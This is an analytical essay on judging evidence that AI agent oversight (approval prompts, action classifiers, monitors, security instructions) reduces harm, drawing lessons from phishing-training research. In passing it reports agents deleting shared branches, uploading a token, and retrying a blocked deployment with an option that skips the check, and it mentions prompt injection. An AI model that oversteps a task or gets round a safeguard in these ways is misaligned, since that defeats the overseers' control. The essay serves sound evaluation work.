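# Judging whether AI oversight interventions work: what phishing-training research teaches about evidence

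## What a claim that oversight works has to show

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, browsing the web, editing files or sending email. Some of these actions can do damage, so companies that deploy agents add safeguards, such as a prompt that asks a person for permission or a second model that checks each command before it runs. An oversight intervention is anything a company adds to an agent's deployment to prevent or catch harmful actions. Companies now sell these interventions. Gartner (2026), a market research company, forecasts that the market for securing AI, which is broader than agent oversight, will grow 68.7% in 2027, to almost $4.8 billion.

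It is harder to find out whether these tools reduce harm than whether they sell. Phishing training, an older security product, presents the same difficulty. Employers have paid for roughly two decades to train their staff not to fall for fraudulent email, and most early studies made the training look effective. Later, large experiments inside working organizations found small effects or none. Most of the reasons the early evidence misled people have little to do with email and also apply to AI agents.

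### Phishing and the training against it

Phishing is a fraud in which an attacker sends a message posing as a colleague, a bank or a software provider and tries to get the reader to click a link, open a file or type in a password. The story in the message, such as a shared document, a parking fine or a changed vacation policy, is called the lure. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, cites a 2023 IBM study in which phishing was the largest single source of successful breaches, at 16%. Email filters have not solved the problem, so employers also train their staff.

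Annual awareness training is a mandatory online course, usually made up of videos and quizzes on a range of threats. In simulated phishing, an employer sends its staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and records who clicks. The failure rate is the share of staff who click. Embedded training adds a lesson to the simulation: an employee who clicks the link immediately sees a page that reveals the trick and explains how to spot the next one. The researchers who proposed it argued from learning science that people learn best by making a real decision and getting immediate feedback. Because only employees who click see the lesson, a failure rate of 10% means that 90% of the staff receive no lesson that month.

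Employers have reasons to buy phishing training that don't depend on whether it works. *Administrative safeguards* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires US organizations that handle medical data to run a security awareness program for their whole workforce, including management. DFS (2023), from New York's financial regulator, requires training for all personnel at least once a year, and this must cover social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines). An employer meets either requirement by providing the training, and neither rule sets a target for what the training should achieve. The medical-data rule also requires periodic evaluation, but this checks an organization's policies against the rule's own requirements. *How to Implement Cybersecurity Workforce Training*, from the US health department (HHS), advises large healthcare organizations to run simulated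 phishing every month and calls it the "most effective means" of teaching staff to detect an attack, but gives no figures.

Insurers also encourage awareness training. The broker Marsh described the security measures it studied in 2023 as "commonly required by underwriters to obtain cyber insurance". According to Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), awareness training with phishing testing is one of the twelve measures that the insurance industry tracks, and one of the four most strongly associated with fewer breach claims. This association may be some evidence that training works, but it could also reflect a selection effect, which is a difference that comes from who ended up in each group and not from the intervention. The analysts used organizations' self-assessments to compare those that had chosen to train with those that had not,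 and an employer careful enough to run phishing tests is probably careful about other things too.

A large industry has grown to meet this demand. In 2023 the private equity firm Vista paid $4.6 billion for KnowBe4, according to Wilson Sonsini (2023), the law firm that advised KnowBe4 on the sale. KnowBe4 (2023) described its product as the world's largest platform for awareness training and simulated phishing. Figures for the size of the market also come partly from sellers. The forecast of $10 billion a year by 2027 goes back to KnowBe4's *Global Spending on Security Awareness Training Predicted to Reach $10 Billion* (2017), which announced a joint report with the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures. *10 Hot Security Awareness Training Companies To Watch in 2026* (Morgan, 2026), by that firm's editor-in-chief, still gives the same number.

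### AI agents and four ways to oversee them

Agents often do harm in mundane ways. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes incidents from the company's internal log of problems with its own agents, including one that deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, or it can pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not currently see the latter in practice. Finally, an attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Prompt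 injection is the most similar of these to phishing, since in both an outsider plants a deceptive message and waits for a person or agent with access to act on it.

Companies use four main kinds of oversight intervention against these failures. With human approval, the agent stops before an action and a person allows or refuses it. An automated action checker replaces that person with software, often a second AI model that reads each proposed action and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. A monitor reads the transcript (the record of what the agent read, wrote and did, sometimes including its written reasoning) and flags suspicious sessions. Monitors can detect bad intentions behind innocent-looking actions, but one that reads the transcript after the fact reduces harm only if somebody responds in time. Security instructions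 tell the agent how to behave, for example never to send passwords outside the company. They can't block an action, so, like awareness training, they can only work by changing what the agent tries to do.

### The causal question

A claim about any of the four has to show how much harm occurs with the tool compared with the same deployment without it. If H₁ is the harm in a year with the tool and H₀ the harm in that same year without it, the tool's effect is H₀ − H₁. Nobody can observe both numbers. A company that installs a checker in January sees H₁ and has to estimate H₀ from something else, such as last year's incidents, another department or a test on invented cases. The quality of the evidence depends largely on how believable that estimate is.

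Randomly assigning subjects to an intervention or control group gives the most reliable estimate of the intervention's effect. With enough subjects, random assignment splits careful and careless people about evenly between the groups, and seasons, news stories and unusually convincing lures affect both alike. The difference in outcomes between the groups is then mostly the effect of the intervention. The table lists the terms commonly used to report such comparisons.

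| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Comparable subjects who do not receive the intervention and show what would have happened without it | Clicks fall from 12% to 9% among trained staff and from 12% to 10% among untrained staff: training explains 1 point of the 3. |
| Randomization | Chance alone decides who receives the intervention | A random draw sends 5,000 of 10,000 employees to training and leaves 5,000 as the control group. |
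| Absolute reduction | The difference between two rates, in percentage points | A fall from 10% to 9% is 1 percentage point. |
| Relative reduction | The same difference as a share of the starting rate | A fall from 10% to 9% is 10%. |
| Miss rate | The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer or checker lets through | A checker stops 80 of 100 dangerous commands: its miss rate is 20%. |
| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless actions that a reviewer or checker blocks | A checker blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless commands: its false-alarm rate is 1%. |
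| Proxy outcome | A measure that is easy to collect and stands in for the harm of interest | An employer counts 1,000 clicks on simulated emails in a year with one real breach. |

A claim that a checker works should include both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, because a checker that blocks everything misses nothing. Even together, these rates don't show what share of its blocks stop dangerous actions, which also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a checker has the rates in the table. It blocks 80 dangerous actions and 999 harmless ones, so if a dashboard reported 1,079 "threats blocked", about 93% of them would be false alarms.

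### From tool installed to harm avoided

For a tool to reduce harm, four things must happen: someone installs it, people or agents use it, it catches bad actions, and this prevents harm that would otherwise have happened. For training and security instructions, the third step is that the employee or agent does not take the bad action. Evidence usually concerns one of these steps, but a claim that an intervention prevented harm needs evidence for all four.

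Installed tools often go unused. In the UC San Diego trial that Ho and colleagues analyzed, over half of embedded training sessions ended within ten seconds. By Anthropic's own count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). An employer's records could still show full deployment in both cases.

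Even when people use an oversight measure, they can still miss a problem. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. A careful reviewer could read that command and approve it because it seemed to match the request.

Catching an action does not always prevent harm, but the step from one to the other gets the least attention, perhaps because they feel like the same thing. The blocked command might have hit only a test system, or something with a good backup. The agent might also try again by another route. In another of Anthropic's examples, a check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent repeated the command with an option that skips the check.

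A checker's catch rate can be much higher than the share of harm it prevents. Suppose that without oversight a company's agents would attempt 100 dangerous actions in a year, 50 of which would do real damage. The company installs a checker that misses 20% of the dangerous actions it checks. It is active in sessions that account for 75 of the 100 actions, and it stops 60. Of those 60, 30 would have done damage, but in 10 of these cases the agent gets the same result with a different command that the checker allows. The checker has therefore prevented 20 of the 50 harms, a relative reduction of 40%, though its maker could accurately say that it catches 80% of the dangerous actions it checks.

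Even the 40% assumes that people behave the same once the checker is there. People who trust a safeguard may leave agents running for longer and on riskier work. If attempts rose from 100 to 170 and everything else stayed in proportion, 51 harms would get through, one more than with no checker. The worry has some basis, since Anthropic presents longer unattended runs as a benefit of auto mode and reports that its business users who adopt it submit about 25% more code changes. The extra work is a gain, and harm per task might still fall while harm per year rises. Anyone claiming that a checker reduces harm should specify whether they mean harm per task or harm per year.

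In phishing, the last link is weak for a different reason. The attacker may need only one click. If a targeted email goes to 20 people who each independently have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8%, the chance of at least one click is still 81%. The employer would measure a drop in clicks of a fifth, while the attacker's chance of getting in would fall by about a thirteenth.

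### Why phishing training is a useful guide

Serious breaches are rare for any single employer. An employer that averages one breach every ten years will have none in about nine years out of ten, even without training, so a year without a breach is almost no evidence about whether the training works. For most companies, it is similarly rare for an agent to wreck a production database. Because these harms are too rare to count, people count something else. For phishing it was clicks, which are easy to collect every month; for agents it tends to be blocked actions or scores on a set of test attacks. Attackers in both fields also adapt. A phisher whose lure stops working writes a new one, and the author of a prompt injection can do the same, so a catch rate against last year's attacks may not hold against next year's.

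Figures on both phishing training and AI oversight often come from companies with a product to sell. A company that sells simulated phishing typically supplies the emails, the lessons and the software that counts the clicks. AI laboratories that sell agents design and publish tests of their own safeguards. The results can still be accurate, but the seller has many choices about what to measure and what to compare it with.

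Phishing training is the closest case to AI oversight that has a long research record. Researchers have run randomized trials on thousands of employees at once, and they still argue about the results. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) describes the efficacy of simulated-phishing training as a "hotly-debated topic" and stresses the need for meaningful measures of it. The comparison has limits, most obviously that a researcher can run the same agent through the same task a thousand times but cannot do that with an employee.

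KnowBe4, whose business had been training employees, now also sells AI oversight. In April 2026 it launched Agent Risk Manager, a product to "secure, monitor, and govern" AI agents. KnowBe4 (2026) presents the product as an extension of its training business, built on 15 years of behavioral data. Like simulated phishing for employees, one feature tests a customer's agents with the prompt injections and social engineering tactics that attackers use. Other features monitor agents' actions as they happen, detect injected instructions, scan for personal data and passwords with more than 20 classifiers, and keep a log for investigators.

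The launch announcement lists these capabilities but gives no evidence that they reduce harm. The automatic inventory of a company's agents would help establish that the tool is installed and connected to them. The detection features are meant to catch bad actions, but the announcement gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate. It also doesn't compare companies that have the product with companies that don't. The one customer it quotes is praising a different product, which uses AI to personalize material for account holders. Launch announcements are rarely research reports, and a tool on its first day has no field record to cite. But KnowBe4 makes a causal claim when it writes that the product addresses the risks of agents by "preventing unauthorized actions".

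## Before-and-after figures and how they can be moved

KnowBe4 publishes far more evidence about its training than about its agent product. Every year it pools the results of its customers' simulated phishing tests and reports the average failure rate before and after training. The latest report (KnowBe4, 2026) covers 42 million simulations across 14.8 million users at 64,000 organizations. The failure rate fell from 33.2% before training to 20.1% within 90 days and 4.2% after a year.

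On July 7, 2026, KnowBe4 published two different figures for the one-year fall. Its press release gives 79%, and the company's blog post on its *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) gives 87%. The fall from the starting rate is (33.2 − 4.2) / 33.2, or 87%. The press release describes its 79% as a drop from 33.2%, but that figure matches the fall from the 90-day rate, (20.1 − 4.2) / 20.1. This looks like a mistake, and it undersells the product. A buyer who saw only the two percentages could not have worked out which was right, so buyers have reason to ask for the rates themselves.

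The fall is large whichever percentage one uses (29 percentage points in absolute terms), but its cause is hard to establish. KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025) describes sending one simulation before any training and another within 90 days of it, then calculating the rate again after 12 months. (That edition's results were almost the same, at 33.1%, 19.8% and 4.1%.) Everyone in the data gets the training, so there is no control group. The size of the dataset doesn't make up for this. Chance hardly affects averages over 14.8 million users, but a systematic difference between the first and last tests would distort them as much as it would with a hundred users.

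### What else changes in a year

The email is the most obvious thing that can change. At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues had data on ten lures sent to randomly chosen groups of the same workforce, including a control group that never saw a lesson. The table gives the failure rates for five of the ten lures.

| Lure | All recipients | Control group (no lesson) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed vacation policy | 30.80% | 31.02% |
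| Traffic ticket | 18.60% | 20.39% |
| Document to sign (Docusign) | 9.63% | 11.06% |
| Open enrollment for benefits | 7.62% | 9.02% |
| Outlook password | 1.82% | 1.62% |

Suppose an employer sends the vacation email in January and the password email in December. Its failure rate falls from 30.80% to 1.82%, a 94% reduction, which is more than KnowBe4 reports for a year of training. Some of the people in those averages had seen a lesson, but the rate for the control group, which had not, falls by 95%, from 31.02% to 1.62%.

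This can happen even if nobody chooses the emails dishonestly. The vacation email and the open enrollment email are both about staff benefits, and a busy security team might treat them as interchangeable, yet switching from the first to the second cuts the failure rate by 75%. KnowBe4's customers may also have made their tests harder over the year, in which case training did more than the figures suggest. Without a control group, or at least a rating of how hard each email was, readers can't tell whether the figures overstate or understate the effect of training.

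The average failure rate can also fall because the customers included in it change. Suppose half of a vendor's customers start at a failure rate of 20% and half at 46%, for an average of 33%. If the worse half all cancel during the year, the remaining customers average 20%, and the vendor can report a fall of almost 40% even though no employee's behavior has changed. Real cancellations are unlikely to be so lopsided and could hardly account for a fall to 4.2% on their own, but they could account for some of it.

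The same thing happens inside a company as people join and leave. KnowBe4 (2023) explained that its one-year figure covered only users who had completed training at least a year earlier, which leaves out recent hires. New employees seem to click more often than their colleagues. In a study of 20 European companies discussed below, they made up less than 10% of the workforce in hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of successful phishing, so their rate was at least about three times that of other employees. Some of that gap may come from a lack of training, but some probably comes from not yet knowing what a normal email from the personnel department looks like, which people learn on the job.

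Under KnowBe4's 2023 definitions, the first and last figures may also not measure the same thing. The baseline counted "any time a user has failed" a test before completing training, while the one-year figure used only each user's last test. If an employer sent several tests before training began, and one failure was enough to count, then people had several chances to fail at baseline and only one at the end. Having more chances can greatly increase the share of people who fail at least once. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. The 2023 wording is ambiguous, however, and the recent figures may not have this problem because the 2025 edition describes a single initial simulation.

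Regression to the mean is a less obvious source of improvement. An especially bad result is usually partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be better whatever anyone does in between. Imagine employees who each have a constant 10% chance of clicking in any month. Those who clicked in March have, by definition, a 100% failure rate for that month, and in April their rate will be about 10%. If the employer gave them a lesson in between, it would see a 90% improvement even if they had learned nothing. An employer that buys training because of one alarming test is in a similar position. More generally, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), an analysis of one organization's simulation records, concludes that such data mix up lasting differences between people with real changes in their behavior, because the people who get the lesson are the ones who clicked.

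Finally, staff may learn to recognize the tests. An employee who has seen a dozen simulations from one vendor has learned things about that vendor's emails that don't help against real phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a study of a large company, describes one way this could happen. The company's mail system put warnings at the top of the simulated emails but not on some suspicious emails that got past its filter. An employee who fell for one simulation might then have learned that a warning meant an exercise. The study also randomized the order of its emails for each participant, because some fooled many more people than others.

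### Rating how hard a lure is

A company that wants to keep its old data can try to correct for the difficulty of the emails. The US standards agency designed the NIST Phish Scale for this and describes it in a user guide (NIST, 2023). The person running the exercise rates each email on its cues and its premise alignment. Cues are visible signs of fraud, such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious web address. Premise alignment is how well the story fits the recipient's work, scored on five elements. An email with few cues and a story that closely fits the recipient's work counts as hard to detect.

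NIST says click rates read on their own can create a "false sense of security", because a low rate may mean only that the email was too easy to spot, irrelevant to the reader or similar to an earlier exercise. Its slides on the Phish Scale show ten click rates from its own research, ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%.

The largest test of the scale comes from a trial of training at a US financial technology firm. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, sent one simulated email to each of 12,511 employees, using 19 templates. Two members of the firm's security staff independently rated each template's difficulty and brought in a third when they could not agree. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones, so the ratings predicted which emails would fool more people.

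They did so only roughly. Click rates for easy and medium emails differed by less than two percentage points, and difficulty explained only 0.7% of the variation in who clicked. That figure would be small for almost any predictor, since clicks are rare yes-or-no events that depend on many things besides the email. Hard emails drew about twice as many clicks as easy ones, while at UC San Diego Health the most effective lure drew 17 times as many as the least effective. The organizations differ, but the contrast suggests that a difficulty rating would solve only part of the problem. Rozema and Davis also wonder how long the scale will stay useful, because AI-written phishing lacks many of the flaws it counts.

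Even on this rough scale, an employer whose staff had learned nothing could cut its click rate from 15.0% to 7.0%, a fall of 53%, by switching from hard emails to easy ones at the firm's rates.

### A year at twenty companies

A fall of about that size is the main result of a careful-looking academic study. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether phishing training works better when staff cannot skip it. They followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company through 2024, using over 13,000 simulated emails. Anyone who clicked a link, opened an attachment or submitted information had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. In January, before this training began, 8.5% of the emails led to an unsafe action. In the last quarter the average was 4.2%, and Tóth and colleagues conclude that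 continuous training halved the risk.

It may have done, but all the employees were in the training program, so the study, like KnowBe4's benchmark, has no untrained group for comparison. No employee received the same template twice, so each person's January and December emails were different. Of the 31 templates, a fake notification from a project-tracking tool fooled 36% of those who got it, while two others, including a parcel delivery notice, fooled nobody. The published list gives each template's overall success rate but not the month it was sent, so readers can't check whether the later emails were easier to spot.

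The calendar also affected the results. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when the companies have mandatory vacations and for one week almost everybody was away. Tóth and colleagues point out this effect and that of new hires, and they acknowledge that staff turnover may obscure the link between training and behavior. They also note that the final rate is close to the industry average of 4.1% for companies with continuing training, taken from KnowBe4's 2025 benchmark. But neither series has a control group, so the similarity does little to confirm either result.

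The study's other headline number is that employees who failed a test and took the course were 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. But the data show only that about 70% of those who fell for one email did not fall for another. To judge the course's effect, we need to know how many would have repeated the mistake anyway, which we can roughly estimate. Overall, 5.1% of the emails led to an unsafe action, and each employee received at most ten. If everyone had a 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails and never learned anything, the chance of falling for none would be 0.949¹⁰, or 59%, and the chance of falling for exactly one would be 10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹, or 32%. So 41% of employees would fall for at least one, and 78% of them would do so only once.

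A workforce that learned nothing could show *fewer* repeat offenders than the trained one did, so the 70% is not evidence of learning. The comparison doesn't mean that the course made people worse either, because real employees differ in how easily they are fooled, and the easily fooled ones push up the number of repeats.

The researchers could have answered the question with a small change to their design. They had already divided employees at random into 30 groups, to balance group sizes and make people in the same department less likely to warn each other. If they had left ten groups without the course for six months and sent all 30 the same emails, they would have had a control group.

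### Moving the number on purpose, or by accident

When an employer sets a target for the failure rate, the people responsible for it have a reason to care about the number itself. Rozema and Davis observe that an organization aiming for a click rate of around 2% may be able to reach it by sending easy lures that look little like the attacks it really faces. Cases of this are hard to document because an easy email chosen to meet a target looks the same as one chosen innocently. Even the person sending the emails may not know what a low click rate means. In *From Compliance to Impact* (2023), a case study of one agency's security awareness program, a staff member saw click rates dip and wondered whether the culture was improving or the phishes were too easy. The rates stayed low afterwards, which the study takes as a sign that employees were well informed, but continuing to send easy emails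 would also have kept them low.

The ways staff can pass a test without reading it are better documented. Simulated phishing emails often contain a hidden marker so that the employer's mail filters let them through. The vendor KnowBe4 uses an email header called X-PHISHTEST by default, though its support pages recommend changing it to something custom. Another vendor's help page, Hoxhunt's *Optional mail flow rule*, explains how administrators can use a hidden string in Hoxhunt's emails to spot a simulation that an employee has forwarded, so that the security team doesn't mistake it for a real attack. But anyone who knows the marker can write a rule to look for it. A forum post titled *Because phishing your own employees is dumb…* gives instructions for doing this in Outlook with the simulations that the University of Wisconsin System sends its staff. The rule flags each simulation on arrival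 and, with one more step, also forwards it to the university's abuse address and puts it in the trash.

An employee who sets up that rule will never click on a simulation and will report every one, probably within seconds. They will be as vulnerable to a real attack as before because, according to the post, the rule does not identify phishing in general. One forum post is weak evidence of how common this is, and most people surely don't bother, but it does show that the trick can raise reporting rates as well as lower click rates.

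If one person recognizes a simulation and warns the office, the failure rate drops and the employer learns little about anyone else. Tóth and colleagues tried to limit such warnings for that reason, but it would be a mistake to discourage them, because an employer should want staff to warn each other in a real attack.

Software can also change the measured failure rate. Many mail systems open the links in incoming emails to check them for malware, and the phishing platform can record this as a click by the employee. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) notes that someone who opens an email without touching the link is still counted as having clicked if the spam filter has already processed it. The problem is common enough that KnowBe4's *Bypass Safe Link and Safe Attachments in Microsoft Defender for Office 365* offers customers a fix for "false clicks". An employer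 that applies such a fix between its first and second tests will see its failure rate fall even if its staff behave no differently.

Technical errors can distort click rates even in a well-run study. At UC San Diego Health, a wrong setting in two of the early months allowed Microsoft's software to visit links in some of the simulated emails, which added false clicks. The researchers removed every click that came from a Microsoft address. In each of two months, the mail system mistakenly quarantined nearly all the simulations meant for one group of employees, and the researchers dropped that group's data for the month. A security team that missed the quarantine error would have recorded a misleadingly low click rate.

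### Clicks as a proxy

Even if an employer avoids all these problems and establishes that training reduces clicks on simulated emails, it still needs to find out whether training reduces breaches. Clicks are only a proxy, and a proxy can improve while the harm stays the same or gets worse.

Medicine has a famous example. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart, and those who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, drugs could suppress these beats effectively, and many doctors prescribed them in the reasonable belief that this would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), investigators tested that belief by taking patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs and randomly assigning them to that drug or a placebo. They had to stop early for two of the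 drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, as doctors had measured, and those beats were associated with a higher risk of death. But suppressing them did not remove the risk, and the drugs had another effect on the heart that killed people. No amount of data on extra heartbeats could have revealed this, because the drugs had worked by that measure in every patient in the trial.

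There is no reason to think phishing training is harmful in the way those drugs were, but the same reasoning applies. Using clicks in place of breaches requires evidence that an intervention which lowers clicks also lowers breaches. Showing that careless clickers cause more breaches is not enough, because if training mainly teaches people to recognize simulations, clicks will fall without any reduction in breaches. Clicks could also understate the benefit of training. If training left the click rate unchanged but got people to raise the alarm sooner, it would prevent damage that a count of clicks would miss.

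For that reason, many security teams now prefer to count reports of phishing. In *From Compliance to Impact*, the agency's security chief said that the most meaningful measure of effectiveness would once have been a drop in incidents. The agency had since come to see reporting as a sign of success, and pointed to an increase in reports of both simulated and suspected real phishing.

An employee who ignores a phishing email protects only themselves, while one who reports it gives the security team a chance to remove it from everyone's inbox. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021), a review of how organizations measure such programs, accordingly treats a high share of people who don't respond at all as a sign of greater risk.

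Rozema and Davis compared when each email was first reported with when it was first clicked. Of the 17 templates that were both reported and clicked, the report came first for 53%, typically by about half an hour. So for roughly half the emails, a fast security team would have had some warning before anyone clicked. The first report of the others would have come too late to prevent the first click, though perhaps not the damage that follows it.

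Reporting rates also have weaknesses. Someone who telephones the help desk has done the right thing but may not be counted. An employee who reports every email from outside the company will have a perfect reporting rate but will send the security team many false alarms. Measuring false alarms requires an exercise that includes legitimate emails as well as fake ones, as the 2021 review notes, and ordinary phishing simulations don't include them. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* calculates a "resilience" score by dividing the reporting rate by the share of staff who submit data to the fake site. This is a sensible measure, but an email that is easy to recognize as phishing is likely to lower the share who submit data and may well raise the reporting rate, so the score still needs a control group.

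### Approvals, alerts and blocks

Like click rates, the figures companies can most easily collect about AI oversight depend as much on which cases happen to arise as on how well the oversight works.

The approval rate is the share of permission prompts that a user approves. In its August 2026 post on auto mode, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them, and suggests that many people click through by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate cannot show it, because the right rate depends on how many of the proposed actions are bad. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, a flawless reviewer approves 99%, and a user who approves 97% is rejecting too many. Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. For contrast, it notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This shows that the same people are willing to say no, but they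 may reject plans for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach, and there is no reason to expect bad plans and dangerous commands to be equally common.

Approval rates also move when users change their settings. Almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. A user who approves 970 of 1,000 prompts has an approval rate of 97%. If a new rule lets through 700 routine commands that the user would have approved anyway, 300 prompts remain, of which the user approves 270, or 90%. An observer might think that the user had started to pay more attention, even though the user is making the same decisions as before.

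Alert counts, the usual output of a monitor, are harder still to interpret. A monitor typically gives each session a suspicion score and raises an alert above some threshold, so whoever sets the threshold can raise or lower the count. Agents that do twice as much work will also produce about twice as many alerts. The company can say that the monitor is catching more if alerts rise and that the agents are behaving better if they fall, so a change in the count can't show whether the oversight works.

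Figures on blocked actions have the same problem, including one in Anthropic's post. Anthropic writes that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at its customer Gusto, a software company for small businesses, include a denial by auto mode's classifier, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure comes from Gusto's own team, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a companion piece on the same blog. Counting sessions was better than counting denials, since a blocked agent may try the same thing several times, and the classifier hands over to a person only after three denials in a row.

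The 10% figure could appear even if the classifier had done no useful work. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If each harmless action checked in a session has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* such actions is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, which reaches 10% when *n* is about 26. So if a typical Gusto session had about 26 checked actions, all harmless, false alarms alone would produce the 10%.

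The calculation depends heavily on how many actions the classifier checks in a session at Gusto, which neither post reports. With five per session, one would expect a false alarm in only 2% of sessions, and most of the denials would need some other cause. With 100, one would expect a false alarm in 33% of sessions, so the real false-alarm rate at Gusto would have to be well below 0.4%. The calculation is also crude because Gusto's engineers do different work from Anthropic's, Anthropic has changed the classifier since it ran those tests, and false alarms probably cluster in certain kinds of session. But one would expect roughly the same figure from a checker that stops only harmless actions, so the figure can't be evidence that the classifier stops harmful ones.

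The number of blocks also depends on how cautious Anthropic makes the classifier. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower step reconsiders what the filter flagged. The quick filter on its own blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. If Anthropic had released only this filter, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 90% chance of at least one denial. By the post's reasoning, that version would be doing nine times as much real work. It would catch somewhat more, since in Anthropic's tests on 52 real cases of an agent going too far, the quick filter missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. But nearly all of the extra denials would interrupt legitimate tasks.

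Vorwerck's article contains some evidence about whether the denials were right. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that the classifier rarely intervened, and that when it did, its reasons made sense and the agent had drifted from the request. Anthropic's post also describes three actions that the classifier stopped inside Anthropic, including an attempt to kill processes across about two thousand computing units, which would have ended other people's training runs. Examples like these are better evidence than the 10% figure because a reader can judge whether each action was dangerous, but they don't show how many of the denials were mistakes.

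Gusto could probably count the dangerous actions that were stopped by using the transcripts it has already searched. Its engineers could draw 200 denials at random and judge whether the user had wanted each blocked action and what it would have damaged. If one session in ten has a denial and 20 of the 200 denials stopped something dangerous, then a dangerous action was stopped in about one session in a hundred. The sample could also show a much higher rate, or no dangerous actions at all.

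## Laboratory tests and benchmarks

A sample of Gusto's denials would show what auto mode stopped, but not what it let through. Measuring misses requires knowing which actions were dangerous, and the easiest way to know is to choose them in advance. Researchers who study phishing training do this in a laboratory by showing volunteers emails already sorted into real and fake. The equivalent for AI models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to test different models.

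Tests like these measure what medical researchers call efficacy, which is how well an intervention works under test conditions. Its effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use. A drug that makes patients so ill that they stop taking it can have high efficacy and low effectiveness. How far a test result carries over to ordinary use depends on whether people or agents receive the intervention the same way outside the test and then face similar cases.

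### Volunteers in a laboratory

The early case for embedded training came from laboratories. In *Protecting People from Phishing* (2007), Kumaraguru and colleagues compared two designs of embedded training with the security notices companies sent out at the time, and found that embedded training worked better. Other researchers followed with role-playing experiments. According to Ho and colleagues, who reviewed this work, the experiments suggested that embedded training helps people identify phishing, that they remember what they learned for at least several days, and that further rounds teach them more. Studies of general awareness courses, mostly with university students, also tended to find that people scored higher on security quizzes after the course or were better at picking phishing emails out of a mixed set.

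There is little reason to doubt these results. Apart from the lesson itself and practice with the quiz, not much can change between a quiz before the lesson and one after it, so this is better evidence about the lesson than a vendor's figures from the start and end of a year. But volunteers study the material because they agreed to, whereas at UC San Diego Health over half of training sessions ended within ten seconds.

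A lesson that works in the laboratory can make little difference to an employer if few staff complete it. Suppose a laboratory test correctly finds that a lesson halves the chance of clicking for anyone who completes it. By the eighth month of the UC San Diego trial, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, and fewer than a quarter of users completed the training material. If a quarter of that 56% completed a lesson, they would make up 14% of the workforce, and halving their clicks would cut the overall failure rate by about 7%, for example from 10% to 9.3%. The cut would be somewhat larger if these people click more often than average, which is likely.

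Volunteers in these tests also know that some of the emails are fake and have nothing else to do, while employees are usually trying to get through an inbox. Volunteers often take the test soon after the lesson, too. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which, four or five months after training, quiz scores were no better than before it, and one in which the gain from a single session disappeared within a month. If that is typical, an annual course leaves staff without its benefit for most of the year.

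In *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training*, Kumaraguru and Sheng (2008) tested embedded training on employees of a Portuguese company and concluded that the laboratory findings held up there. However, Ho and colleagues point out that some workplace studies that reported positive results, including one by Kumaraguru and colleagues, compared failure rates over time without a true control group.

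Proofpoint, which sells phishing training and supplied the platform UC San Diego Health used, now accepts that the early evidence was misleading. It writes that large randomized controlled trials found "almost zero efficacy" for annual training and phishing programs. It thinks the artificial setting of laboratory studies is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

### Security instructions for agents

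The password-manager company 1Password has built a similar test for AI agents, the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM), described in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026). Each of its 30 scenarios gives a model a routine office task, along with simulated email, web browsing, forms and a password vault. The task contains a trap, such as a link to an imitation login page. The score depends on whether the model warns the user, whether it refuses, and whether it carries out the dangerous action. An action counts as a critical failure if it would have leaked passwords, lost money or compromised a system.

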